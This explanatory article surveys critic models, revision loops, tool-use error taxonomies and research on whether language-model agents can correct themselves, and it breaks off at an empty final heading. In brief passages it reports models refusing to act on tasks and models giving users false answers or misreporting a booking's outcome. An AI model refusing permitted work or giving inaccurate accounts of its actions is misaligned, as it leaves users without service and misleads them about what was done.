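# Critic models and self-correction in tool-using AI agents

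## How a critic corrects an agent

In research on AI agents, a critic is a model that reads what an agent has done or is about to do and returns a judgement, usually in words, so that the agent can revise. Critics are useful because language models that operate software pick the wrong program, fill in values that nobody gave them, and sometimes report a success as a failure. A critic may catch such a mistake before it does damage, but it may also miss it or flag something correct as wrong. If the agent follows mistaken criticism, it makes its own work worse.

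### The agent and its record

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with a scaffold, which consists of the model's instructions, a memory, a set of tools, and the control logic that connects them. The tools are outside programs, such as a search engine or a booking system. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a request containing the tool's name and arguments. The scaffold passes the request to the program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes its next step, which may be another call or a message to the user.

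Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, put this formally. The agent starts from a record $s_0$ that holds only its standing instructions and the task. At step $t$ it picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of the record so far, $s_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and both go on the end:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

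where the sign $\oplus$ stands for appending. This repeats until the agent takes an action that ends the task or uses up its allowance of steps. The complete record is the agent's trajectory.

Because the agent works from the whole record, a mistake at one step stays in view at every later step, and the agent may build on it. For the same reason, a critic can correct the agent by adding text to the record, without access to the model's internals or any retraining. The critic reads $s_t$ and writes a critique $c_t$, and the agent chooses its next action from $s_t \oplus c_t$, the record with the critique appended.

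### One turn of the loop

*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to recognise types of tool error, and illustrates those errors with a bus booking. A user asks for a seat on a bus. The assistant asks where they are leaving from and where they are going, and the user answers Vancouver to Seattle. According to its description, the assistant's search tool, FindBus, requires the departure city, the destination and the date, while the number of travellers is optional. The user hasn't given the date, so the assistant should ask for it.

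The agent calls FindBus with the date 15 March 2019, which appears nowhere in the conversation. The search returns two buses, and the agent drafts a reply offering the first, at 7:30 for 32 dollars.

The critic then receives the conversation up to and including this turn, the descriptions of the available tools and, in this system, a list of error types with definitions. It needs the tool descriptions because the conversation alone does not show that FindBus requires a date. The critic returns a verdict and explains that the tool requires a leaving date, the user has not given one, and the assistant should have asked for it before searching. Hamad and colleagues call this error "premature invocation". If the turn had been sound, the critic would have returned a stock sentence saying so, and the conversation would have continued.

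The assistant reads the critique and the history, then rewrites its turn to ask, "When are you leaving?" The user, who never sees the first draft, replies that they want one ticket for the 12th. The assistant searches for 12 March, finds a bus at 6:40 for 29 dollars, and books it. Researchers call this cycle of action, critique and revised action a revision loop.

Suppose the critic had missed the error. The drafted reply gives a time and a price but no date, so a user who means to travel on the 12th has no reason to object and may well ask for the 7:30 bus. The assistant then calls the booking tool with the date already in its record, the 15th, and the tool returns a confirmation. Both tools have worked as designed, but the user holds a ticket for the wrong day. Hamad and colleagues distinguish "action tools", which change something in the world, from tools that only look things up. An invented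 date does little harm in a search but much more when the assistant uses it to make a booking.

A critic can also raise a false alarm, which causes an error where there was none. Suppose the user has given the date and the number of tickets, and the assistant has correctly searched for 12 March. The critic objects that the user never gave a time of day, but FindBus doesn't take one. If the assistant obeys, it will drop a correct search and ask the user a needless question. That is a small nuisance, but it is also an error by the definitions of Hamad and colleagues, whose list of errors includes not making a tool call when the assistant already has everything the call requires.

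### Choices in building the loop

The loop can take many forms, and some of the disagreement over whether critics work comes from comparing different ones.

The critic can be a separate model, but the simplest option is the agent's own model under a different prompt. If that model gets no new information when it reviews its work, the procedure is called intrinsic self-correction. Its weakness is that whatever led the model to invent a date may also lead it to approve the date. *SAFE* (2026) favours a separate verifier, arguing that a model that has taken a faulty step may not see what is wrong with it, particularly if judging the step means checking what the evidence supports. A separate critic also has the practical advantage that developers can change it without changing the agent, as Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) could with the reviewing model and its instructions in *Reinforced Agent*.

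A separate critic, however, does not necessarily know more than the agent. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), one version of the reviewer sees only what the agent sees, which is the conversation, the agent's policy and the tool descriptions. That would be enough to catch the missing bus date, but not to find out whether the 6:40 bus still runs. The critic would need outside evidence for that, meaning information the model did not produce itself. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let a model consult a search engine or run code before judging its own answer. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives the critic a working copy of the agent's environment, restored to the step under review, where it can check things without affecting the real one.

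Critics also differ in when they check a tool call. Ta and colleagues have their reviewer inspect each call before it runs, because some actions are hard to undo, such as deleting an alarm that should have been changed. ToolCritic's input, by contrast, already contains the tool's result. In another example from Hamad and colleagues, a user mentions a class that evening from 8 to 10, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sets an alarm for 8 without being asked. After the critic flags the mistake, the revised reply asks whether the user would like an alarm. But the tool has already run, so the alarm stays set unless something also deletes it.

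A critic that reviews a tool call before it runs can miss errors because it has no result to inspect. Hamad and colleagues describe an assistant that books a ticket, receives a confirmation, and then tells the user that the booking failed. Only a critic that reads the confirmation can catch this error. An early critic may also treat the missing result as a fault. When Ta and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both agent and critic, the critic kept rejecting valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, although no call had run yet. Needless extra rounds occurred in 23% of cases, and an explicit instruction that a tool call is a complete step cut this to 8%.

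A critic's output can be a single number. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that scores and verdicts work well for ranking candidate actions but don't supply a better one. In the bus example, "wrong" leaves the agent to guess whether the fault lies in the tool, the cities or the date, while "The user has not given a date" makes the next step nearly obvious. Many systems return both a verdict and an explanation. Ta and colleagues' reviewer returns its reasoning, a short message, and a yes or no on whether there is an error. The yes or no controls the loop, and the message goes to the agent. Some critics also propose the corrected action, which is convenient but risky if the critic is wrong.

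Systems also differ in when they call the critic. ToolCritic checks every turn. Polezhaev and colleagues compare three other methods: calling the critic once at a random step within a fixed window, calling it with a fixed probability at every step, and letting the agent consult it as a tool, up to three times per task in their main tests. They note that advice on a fixed schedule may come too early, too late or when the agent needs none. Letting the agent decide avoids this, but the agent must then recognise that it needs help, and one that has just made up a date may show no sign of doubt.

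Gou and colleagues end the loop when the critique identifies no errors or after a set number of rounds. In their question-answering tests, they also stop when the answer stays the same through two corrections in a row. Ta and colleagues likewise continue until the reviewer approves or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. In their example, the agent requests New York's weather in Celsius, the reviewer objects that an American city calls for Fahrenheit, and the second attempt passes. ToolCritic allows one revision and sends it to the user unchecked, which saves time but lets through any errors in the revision.

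*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) examines when to stop the correction loop if the verifier may accept bad work or reject good work and the repairer may introduce new errors. Under those conditions, accuracy can rise, peak and then decline as the loop continues. Review also takes time. Using GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer, with up to five rounds of review, Ta and colleagues measured an average of 7.87 seconds for a single request, compared with 1.27 without a reviewer. The average for a whole customer-service conversation rose from about 159 seconds to 384.

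### The other meaning of "critic"

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, had critics long before language models did, and the word means something different there. In an actor-critic method, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the actor is the policy that chooses actions and the critic is a learned estimate of value: how much reward to expect from a given situation, or from a given action in it. Its output is a number. After each action, training can compare what happened with what the critic predicted:

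$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $V$ the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. A positive $\delta_t$ means that things went better than expected, and training makes the action more likely; a negative one makes it less likely. The purpose is to steady the learning, since the final outcome of a long task is a noisy guide to the merit of any one step.

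In the bus booking example, a critic of this kind might lower its estimate of success from 0.7 to 0.4 after the premature search. Over many such episodes, the assistant would learn to search less hastily. But the number contains no information about the date, and it doesn't help the current user. Here we consider critics that write feedback, which the agent reads and acts on during the task without any change to its parameters.

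The two meanings of "critic" can overlap. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, argue that a single number lumps together many kinds of failure and gives a language model little information about how to improve. Their critic predicts in words how the rest of the task will go, then explains whether the agent's action was good. The agent revises its action using that explanation, and training makes it more likely to produce the revised version. Polezhaev and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, but to train the critic, which writes advice, while the agent stays fixed.

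### Three points in dispute

The first difficulty is that a critic may not notice an error. The search for 15 March returned ordinary fares and no error message, so a critic that reacts only to visible failures would have missed the problem. How far anyone should rely on critics depends partly on how often agents fail without visible signs and whether critics can learn to look for such failures.

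Researchers also differ over whether a critic should work from a list of error types. Hamad and colleagues built their critic around eight types. Polezhaev and colleagues used no list and rewarded their critic based only on whether the agent then succeeded. The label "premature invocation" may not give the agent any information that the comment "you have no date" doesn't.

A critic that predicts failure accurately can still make an agent perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that critics with high accuracy in offline tests lowered agents' performance by as much as 26 percentage points in unfavourable conditions. Li and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention on runs that would have succeeded anyway, and every one lowered the average score. A critic's usefulness therefore depends on how often the agent would fail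 without it, as well as on how well the critic tells good work from bad.

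## What goes wrong in tool use and how the errors are classified

An error taxonomy is a fixed list of error types with definitions. Researchers use it to label an agent's failures, and some also use it to train or prompt a critic. The main taxonomies overlap, but they don't all classify the same thing. Some describe faults in the text of a tool call, one describes bad moves in a conversation, and another classifies failures by which part of the system is defective. The invented bus date therefore gets three quite different labels from four taxonomies.

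### Where the lists come from

*ToolTalk* (2023), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for assistants that use tools in conversation, gave an early classification of tool-use errors. It sorted those made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into premature tool calls, faulty reasoning, and incorrect calls to the correct tool.

Most benchmarks reported only how often a model succeeded, so *SpecTool* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors into seven types. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2025) renamed the benchmark *ToolScan* a year later, and most later work uses that name. Five of the types cover the tool's name, the names, values and types of its arguments (the inputs it takes, which some papers call parameters), and the format of the whole call. For instance, when asked for horror films released between 1970 and 2020, GPT-4 wrote "releasestart" where the tool expects "startyear", which is an incorrect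 argument name. The other two types concern the number of calls. GPT-3.5 made insufficient calls when it looked up a film but never made the second call that would have found where to stream it.

To measure these errors, Kokane and colleagues took queries from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4 reword them or add constraints and irrelevant details. Human annotators then marked the calls that would answer each of the 150 resulting queries, allowing for more than one correct route. For five of the seven types, a model's score is

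$$\frac{N-N_e}{N},$$

where $N$ is the largest number of steps the model may take and $N_e$ is the number of calls that contain the error. A score of 1 means no errors of that type. The other two types, missing calls and wrong values, require a comparison with the annotated route, because a call with the wrong value can look perfectly well formed.

For *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on samples from four existing benchmarks and derived five error types from the recurring failures. Four are model errors: choosing an unsuitable tool, calling a tool that doesn't exist, using the wrong key (name) for a parameter, and giving a parameter the wrong value. The fifth covers faults in the environment, such as a timeout or a missing permission. Since the observed failures involved few tools, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate them across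 many more, then checked the results by hand and kept about 19%. The proportions of errors in the finished test set therefore partly reflect how it was designed.

Hamad and colleagues drew ToolCritic's eight error types from a review of earlier work, which traced tool errors to failures in following instructions, reasoning and planning. Their list is the only one of the four built around a conversation with a user. In three of the types, the assistant makes no call. It may hesitate although it has everything it needs, tell the user it has done something it hasn't, or make up information that a tool should have supplied. Hamad and colleagues also separate errors in required arguments from errors in optional ones, arguing that a wrong required argument usually means the assistant misunderstood the user or the tool's specification, while a wrong optional one may be a slip over a minor detail.

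In *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Winston and Just approach tool-use failures as software engineers. They surveyed 13 systems and then studied the published results of two. Gorilla is a model trained to write a single call to a machine-learning tool, and Chameleon is a system in which a language model plans a sequence of tools to answer a question. For Gorilla, they described about 5% of the failures in free text, grouped the descriptions, and wrote rules to classify the rest. For Chameleon, they sorted a 10% sample by hand. Two of the six root causes in their final list, badly built tool inputs and misread tool outputs, seem to come from the survey, since neither is among the causes they report for the two systems.

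The table matches the types by their definitions. A dash means that a list has no type for the fault.

| Fault | Kokane and colleagues (7 types) | Huang and colleagues (5) | Hamad and colleagues (8) | Winston and Just (6 causes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a real but unsuitable tool | Insufficient API calls (indirectly) | Tool selection | Tool prediction | Tool selection |
| Calls a tool that doesn't exist | Incorrect function name | Tool hallucination | Tool prediction | Tool selection |
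| Leaves out a call it should make | Insufficient API calls | – | Non-invocation hesitation, confirmation or hallucination | Tool selection |
| Calls before the user has given the needed details | – | – | Premature invocation | Tool input construction |
| Uses a wrong argument name | Incorrect argument name | Parameter key | Required or optional arguments | Tool input construction |
| Leaves out a required argument | Incorrect argument value | Parameter key | Required arguments | Tool input construction |
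| Gives a wrong value | Incorrect argument value | Parameter value | Required or optional arguments | Tool input construction |
| Gives a value of the wrong type | Incorrect argument type | Parameter value | Required or optional arguments | Tool input construction |
| Repeats an identical call | Repeated API calls | – | – | – |
| Writes a call that the software can't read | Invalid format | – | – | Constrained decoding |
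| Misreads the tool's result | – | – | Observation reasoning | Tool output parsing |
| The tool or service fails | – | Environment | – | Tool error |
| No available tool can do the job | – | – | – | Tool set |

### One failed booking under each list

In the bus booking that no critic stopped, the user wants to travel on the 12th, but the assistant searches for the 15th, an invented date, and books a seat for that day.

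Kokane and colleagues would classify this as an incorrect argument value, which occurs twice, in the search and in the booking. Huang and colleagues would call it a parameter value error. The two lists agree because both are based on comparing the call with a correct one. Hamad and colleagues would classify the search as a premature invocation. If the assistant had happened to guess the 12th, the search would still have been premature, but there would be no error under the first two lists because the call would have matched the correct one. Winston and Just would record an incorrect response as the observed failure and faulty construction of the tool's input as the cause.

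If the assistant leaves the date out of the call, Kokane and colleagues count the missing argument as an incorrect value, while Huang and colleagues count it as a key error. The two papers' counts of "value errors" therefore measure different things.

The lists also differ in how they classify a call to the wrong tool. In an example from Hamad and colleagues, the assistant calls FindFlights for a user who asked for a bus. Huang and colleagues have an error type for this, but Kokane and colleagues don't, because their "incorrect function name" covers only names that are not on the list of tools. In their results, a call to a real but unsuitable tool appears as a missing call to the right one. They found that models often confused tools with similar names, and that this showed most clearly in the score for insufficient calls. That score alone might suggest that the models stop too early. Both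 Huang and colleagues and Kokane and colleagues have a type for calls to tools that don't exist, whereas Winston and Just put nonexistent and unsuitable tools under the same cause.

Most of the lists leave out some of the failures that could spoil this booking. An assistant that sends the booking call twice may buy two tickets, but only Kokane and colleagues include repeated calls as an error type. If the bus company's server times out, only the lists by Huang and colleagues and by Winston and Just cover the failure.

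### Symptoms, causes and knock-on errors

The same visible failure can have different causes. Winston and Just found that about 40% of Gorilla's failures ended with no usable tool. In some cases the model had invented a tool, in others it had named none, and in others it had written a call but omitted the marker that the surrounding software uses to find it. Teaching the model to choose better tools would not fix the missing marker, which requires a change to the output format.

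A tool failure can also be invisible in the final answer. When Chameleon's tools produced no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, a built-in rule picked the first option. Winston and Just found that 28% of the system's correct answers came from this rule. A critic that checked only final answers would have accepted them all.

*Tools Fail* (2024) traces a wrong tool result to the tool's input, the context the agent has built up, or the tool itself. If a search returns buses for the wrong day, the agent may have invented the date, an earlier step may have garbled it, or the search program may have mixed up the day and the month. The result looks the same in each case. A critic that always attributes the error to the call will be right in the first case, but in the third it will make the agent revise a call that was already correct.

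Errors can also have deeper causes than these lists cover. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, discusses NoisyToolBench, a benchmark in which users leave out details that a tool requires. Models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking, and the benchmark's creators blamed training that rewards predicting the next piece of text. That may well be right, but nobody can determine it from the record of a conversation. "Premature invocation" is a more modest explanation. It identifies what the assistant should have done, which an agent needs to know in order to revise, but not why the assistant didn't do it.

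One error often causes others. Hamad and colleagues note that a premature call may lead to missing or incorrect arguments, and they designed ToolCritic to report only the primary error. This is sensible in the bus example, since an agent told only that the date is wrong may try another date, while one told that it called too soon will ask the user. The choice also affects the statistics. Kokane and colleagues count errors by call, which gives two for the failed booking, while counting only primary errors gives one. An agent that builds on one early mistake will therefore look worse when errors are counted by call.

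The primary error is not always obvious. Huang and colleagues saw models call a failing tool repeatedly and, when that didn't help, give the user a false answer. The tool's failure came first and led to the rest, but a critic should correct the false answer, because the agent could have reported the failure and stopped. A rule that always labels the earliest fault would classify the whole episode as an environment error.

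### Two lists called ToolScan

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) train agents to recover from tool failures, using data they describe as aligned with ToolScan's seven error types. They list these as tool hallucination, argument hallucination, failed tool calls, partial execution, invalid tool output (which they call output hallucination), faulty reasoning between steps, and re-entrant failures, which concern how an agent handles errors through retries and fallbacks. The ToolScan paper, by Kokane and colleagues, gives a different list: insufficient calls, repeated calls, invalid format, incorrect function names, and incorrect argument names, values and types. The difference doesn't seem to come from a revision of the ToolScan paper, since the version with the newer title still reports results under the original labels. Albayaydh and colleagues (2026) also give the original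 seven.

Some entries in the two lists correspond. Tool hallucination is the same fault as an incorrect function name, and argument hallucination, which Vuddanti and colleagues explain as missing or invalid input, covers much of what Kokane and colleagues divide among names, values and types. Partial execution differs from insufficient calls because Vuddanti and colleagues use it to mean incomplete output from a tool. Their list has no separate entry for repeated calls or invalid format, while Kokane and colleagues do not include reasoning errors or invalid tool outputs among their types.

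The failures that PALADIN's agents meet in training differ even more from ToolScan's. Vuddanti and colleagues list eleven examples, including an overloaded server, a rate limit, a rejected access key, a timeout and a garbled response. Only one, a malformed request, is clearly the agent's own mistake, though a couple of others may result from a mistyped address. Huang and colleagues' scheme would class most of the eleven as environment errors. Kokane and colleagues excluded such errors from ToolScan by making its environments deterministic, so that outcomes would depend only on the model's choices.

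PALADIN's measurements of recovery are still valid for the failures it injected, but the difference between its categories and ToolScan's limits what they imply. A developer might learn from ToolScan's tests that a model often leaves out necessary calls, then choose PALADIN's training because it is described as covering "all seven ToolScan error categories". The resulting agent would have plenty of practice at handling timeouts and perhaps none at noticing a missing call. A survey that matched lists by their titles would also wrongly count PALADIN as a second study supporting ToolScan's categories.

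The word "hallucination" causes a similar but smaller problem. Huang and colleagues use it for a non-existent tool, Hamad and colleagues for information made up in place of a tool call, and Vuddanti and colleagues for invalid tool output. A claim that a critic catches most hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

### Which errors are common

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* that the main challenge has shifted from writing a tool call correctly to working out what to do. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, contains 1,024 tasks in 256 conversations based on patterns in real users' logs. Users pack several requests into one message, omit things they said earlier, and move between tasks and small talk. Yu and colleagues tested 57 models and broke down the errors of 16 of them, all from 2025 or earlier.

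Values of the wrong type, a purely formal error, make up 1.1% to 3.5% of each model's errors. For nine of the 16 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet (19.6%) and Grok-4 (24.1%), the largest category combines wrong tool names with missing information, so its size is only an upper limit on how often a model picked the wrong tool. Redundant calls are the largest category for two models, including GPT-5 (31.7%). The claim that wrong tools and redundant calls now dominate is therefore fair for most of these models. The other five most often fail by refusing to act, which accounts for 33.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors.

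These figures are shares of each model's errors, so a small share of one type may mean only that another was more frequent. Redundant calls make up only 4.4% of the errors of xLAM-2-70B, a model specialised for tool use, but wrong names and missing information make up 30.7%. Yu and colleagues warn that such a low figure can hide a failure to start the task properly. Counts are easier to interpret. GPT-5 failed 521 of the 1,024 tasks, and its percentages imply that about 165 of those failures came from redundant calls and about seven from values of the wrong type.

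It is less certain that this is a shift over time, because WildToolBench is a single round of tests. Earlier results suggest that strong models already got most of the formalities right. In the 2024 tests by Kokane and colleagues, GPT-4 had a perfect score for format and its lowest score, 0.84, for making enough calls. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.71 for format and 0.49 for argument types. This difference between strong and weak models in the same year was large enough to account for much of the apparent change over time.

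The mix of errors also depends on the tasks. Huang and colleagues' counts for GPT-4o across their four benchmarks total 109 unsuitable tools, 53 wrong values, ten imaginary tools and eight key errors. But 70 of the 109 unsuitable tools came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. On NESTFUL, where the output of one call feeds into the next, the model called imaginary tools ten times and unsuitable ones only four. A developer deciding which errors a critic should look for would do better to count failures on the tasks the agent will perform than to rely on a general ranking.

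### How complete the lists are

Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than sixty named error categories and merged them into six clusters, one of which covers tool calls. They find it somewhat reassuring that separate research teams drew overlapping distinctions. The argument has some force, but the teams built on earlier work. Hamad and colleagues, for example, derived their types from earlier literature and cite ToolTalk, whose short list already included premature calls. Merging categories can also create agreement that was not there before. Albayaydh and colleagues group invented function names with wrong numbers of calls because they consider both to be failures to identify the tool, but an agent that calls the right tool twice has identified it correctly.

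Hamad and colleagues make the most direct claim of completeness. They reviewed 100 dialogues in which Claude 3 Sonnet was the assistant and found no error outside their eight types. They concede that no taxonomy can be exhaustive but consider theirs highly comprehensive in practice. The result is useful evidence about common errors in that setting, but weaker evidence about rare ones. If 3% of dialogues contained a ninth type of error, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

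The setting was also narrow. All the dialogues came from one dataset, which has at most one tool call per turn. Hamad and colleagues acknowledge that several calls in a turn would require new error types. In their main experiments, they also gave the assistant the correct conversation history at every turn, even if its earlier replies had been wrong. This keeps the conversation coherent, but it prevents an early mistake from affecting later turns. If the 100 dialogues were produced the same way, they could not include errors that carry over between turns, such as an agent booking a ticket for a date it had invented three turns earlier.

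Failures from a different setting test these classifications better. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, studied τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with GPT-4o as both the customer and the agent. Human evaluators read the conversations and sorted the failures into four types by cause. One type is violation of the company's policy. In one case the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed from an order that no longer had the status "delivered", which the shop's rules require for an exchange. The agent chose the right tool for the customer's request, and the details could all have been correct. This error doesn't fit comfortably into any of the eight ToolCritic types, or into the types of Kokane and colleagues or Huang and colleagues. Another type is an error by the simulated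 customer, who drifts away from the instructions and asks for the wrong thing, so a critic that blamed the agent for the resulting mismatch would be correcting the wrong party.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) exposes further gaps in existing classifications. It has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't, and it distinguishes skipping a needed tool, ignoring a tool's result, making up information, and calling a tool unnecessarily. An agent may look up a figure correctly and then answer with a different one remembered from training. Hamad and colleagues could classify this error under observation reasoning, but a list that covers only faulty calls would miss it. Unnecessary calls have no clear place among their eight types, although WildToolBench suggests that redundant calls are among the most common errors.

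A taxonomy built only from recorded failures can also miss errors in responses that were scored as successes. The standard test for Gorilla checks whether the tool exists and belongs to the right general field, without running anything. Winston and Just took 30 responses that had passed this test and tried to run the accompanying code. None of it ran without repairs, and even after small fixes, only four examples did what the user had asked. This is unsurprising, since Gorilla's training targeted the call and not the surrounding code. Winston and Just say that their own list of errors may not be comprehensive.

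A critic trained on a fixed list of errors may mishandle an error that the list omits. Each of ToolCritic's training examples carried one of the eight error labels or "no error", so ToolCritic has no suitable label for the forbidden exchange of the office chair. It may apply the closest label and lead the agent to change correct arguments, or it may let the exchange go through.

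## The case for critique based on outside evidence

A critic that has read only what the agent has read can reread that material but has no new information. Some researchers conclude that the quality of a critique depends on the information available to the critic, and that developers should therefore give it something to check against, such as a search engine or a set of tests. This view developed in 2023, during a dispute over whether language models could correct themselves at all. Most of the evidence comes from questions, arithmetic and short programs, because these have known answers, and it applies only partly to agents.

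### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, one model writes a draft, then repeatedly comments on it and rewrites it, with no further training. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-Refine as effective but limited to tasks with a single output, and presents a loop for agents that take many steps.

In Reflexion, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the score and the trajectory into a written lesson. The actor then starts again with its most recent lessons in context. Shinn and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer, and their agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The evaluator was a crude rule that triggered a lesson when the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or had taken more than 30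 actions, but it was based on what happened in the simulated house. Each new attempt also began in a reset house, whereas an agent that has booked the wrong bus may not be able to start over.

HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one and reported to the agent only whether they matched. Researchers call such an evaluator an oracle because it uses correct answers that a deployed system would not have.

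### CRITIC

Gou and colleagues used tools that a deployed system could have. In CRITIC, a model $M$ receives a task $x$ and a prompt $\wp$ containing a few worked examples, and writes a first answer $\hat y_0$. In each round it checks the current answer with a set of tools $T$ and writes a critique:

$$c_i \sim P_M(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat y_i,\ T).$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the critique from its probability distribution over texts, given everything to the right of the bar. If the critique indicates that the answer is correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the model writes its next answer from the task, the previous answer and the critique:

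$$\hat y_{i+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat y_i \oplus c_i).$$

Without $T$, the formulas describe intrinsic self-correction, and Gou and colleagues ran that version too.

The tool depends on the task. For factual questions, the model writes Google queries and reads up to 400 characters from the top result, with at most three rounds of correction. For maths problems, it writes a Python program, and the interpreter returns either an error message or the computed result. This runs for up to four rounds, stopping early if two revisions leave the result unchanged. For toxicity, the model continues a passage likely to draw out abusive text, and Perspective, a service that scores toxicity, returns the worst attribute, for example "39% toxicity of insult". The loop ends after four rounds or once the overall score falls below 10%.

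The table gives results for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The first two rows are each averages over three datasets. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Task | First answer | CRITIC without tools | CRITIC | CRITIC on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (F1) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Maths problems (% correct) | 76.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
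| Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries (%) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 | – |

For factual questions, most of the gain came from the search engine. In maths, 5.5 of the 7 points gained came without the interpreter, so the claim that outside feedback is crucial fits this model's maths results rather poorly. It fits the results of text-davinci-003, a slightly older model, a little better. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that model's own critiques lowered its score by 1.8 points, while critiques with the interpreter raised it by 2.1. On another set, SVAMP, its score fell by 3.3 points even with the interpreter. An interpreter shows whether a program runs and what it computes, but not whether the program represents the problem correctly. The fall in toxicity is the most dramatic result and the easiest to overrate, since Perspective supplied both the critique and the final score.

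In the last column, an oracle identified the wrong answers and CRITIC revised only those, so it could not spoil a right answer. With the oracle, text-davinci-003's loss of 3.3 points on SVAMP became a gain of 7. A deployed system has to correct answers without knowing which are wrong, so only the ordinary CRITIC column predicts how well it would do. The "CRITIC" that Vuddanti and colleagues compare with PALADIN is a simulated baseline, so its scores do not come from this system.

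### The objection from 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the reported improvement would remain without an oracle. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who built CRITICTOOL.) They chose tests with reported gains from Reflexion and a similar method, RCI. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

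| Model and test | First answer (% correct) | Oracle stops the loop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on two of the tests and 100 on HotpotQA, so its smaller differences may be noise, but GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA is not noise. That test is multiple choice, and its wrong options often look relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer nudged it towards another option.

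The same test shows how much an oracle can inflate a method's score. Each question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had responded to every "wrong" by guessing at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two guesses would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%. Self-correction reached 89.7%, so most of its gain requires no insight into the errors.

Huang and colleagues also tried three different review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none improved the results. They then checked two other explanations for earlier successes: extra computation and a poor first prompt. To check the first, they had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems, producing nine responses per problem. The debate got 83.0% right, while a simple majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2%. To check the second, they returned to a task on which Self-Refine had reported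 a large gain, writing text that includes a given set of words. When they stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators without special expertise labelled four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none only 52.87% of the time.

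Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the error, had it redo that step, and let it continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, 18% to 44% of the wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when it redid a random step. Between 0% and 11% of the right answers became wrong. The model could therefore use information about its errors that it couldn't reliably produce. The locations came from an oracle. In a simulation, gains began to exceed losses on most puzzles when the locations were right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model that Tyen and colleagues trained to find errors was right only 6% to 38% of the time.

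*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that models struggled to find the first mistake in a maths solution even when given a reference solution. But Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a model may be able to fix an error without finding it. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 29% when asked to check its work. It may have solved some of the problems again from scratch. Li asked for corrections only of solutions already known to be wrong, so the experiment didn't measure how many right answers the same request would have spoiled.

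### What a fair test requires

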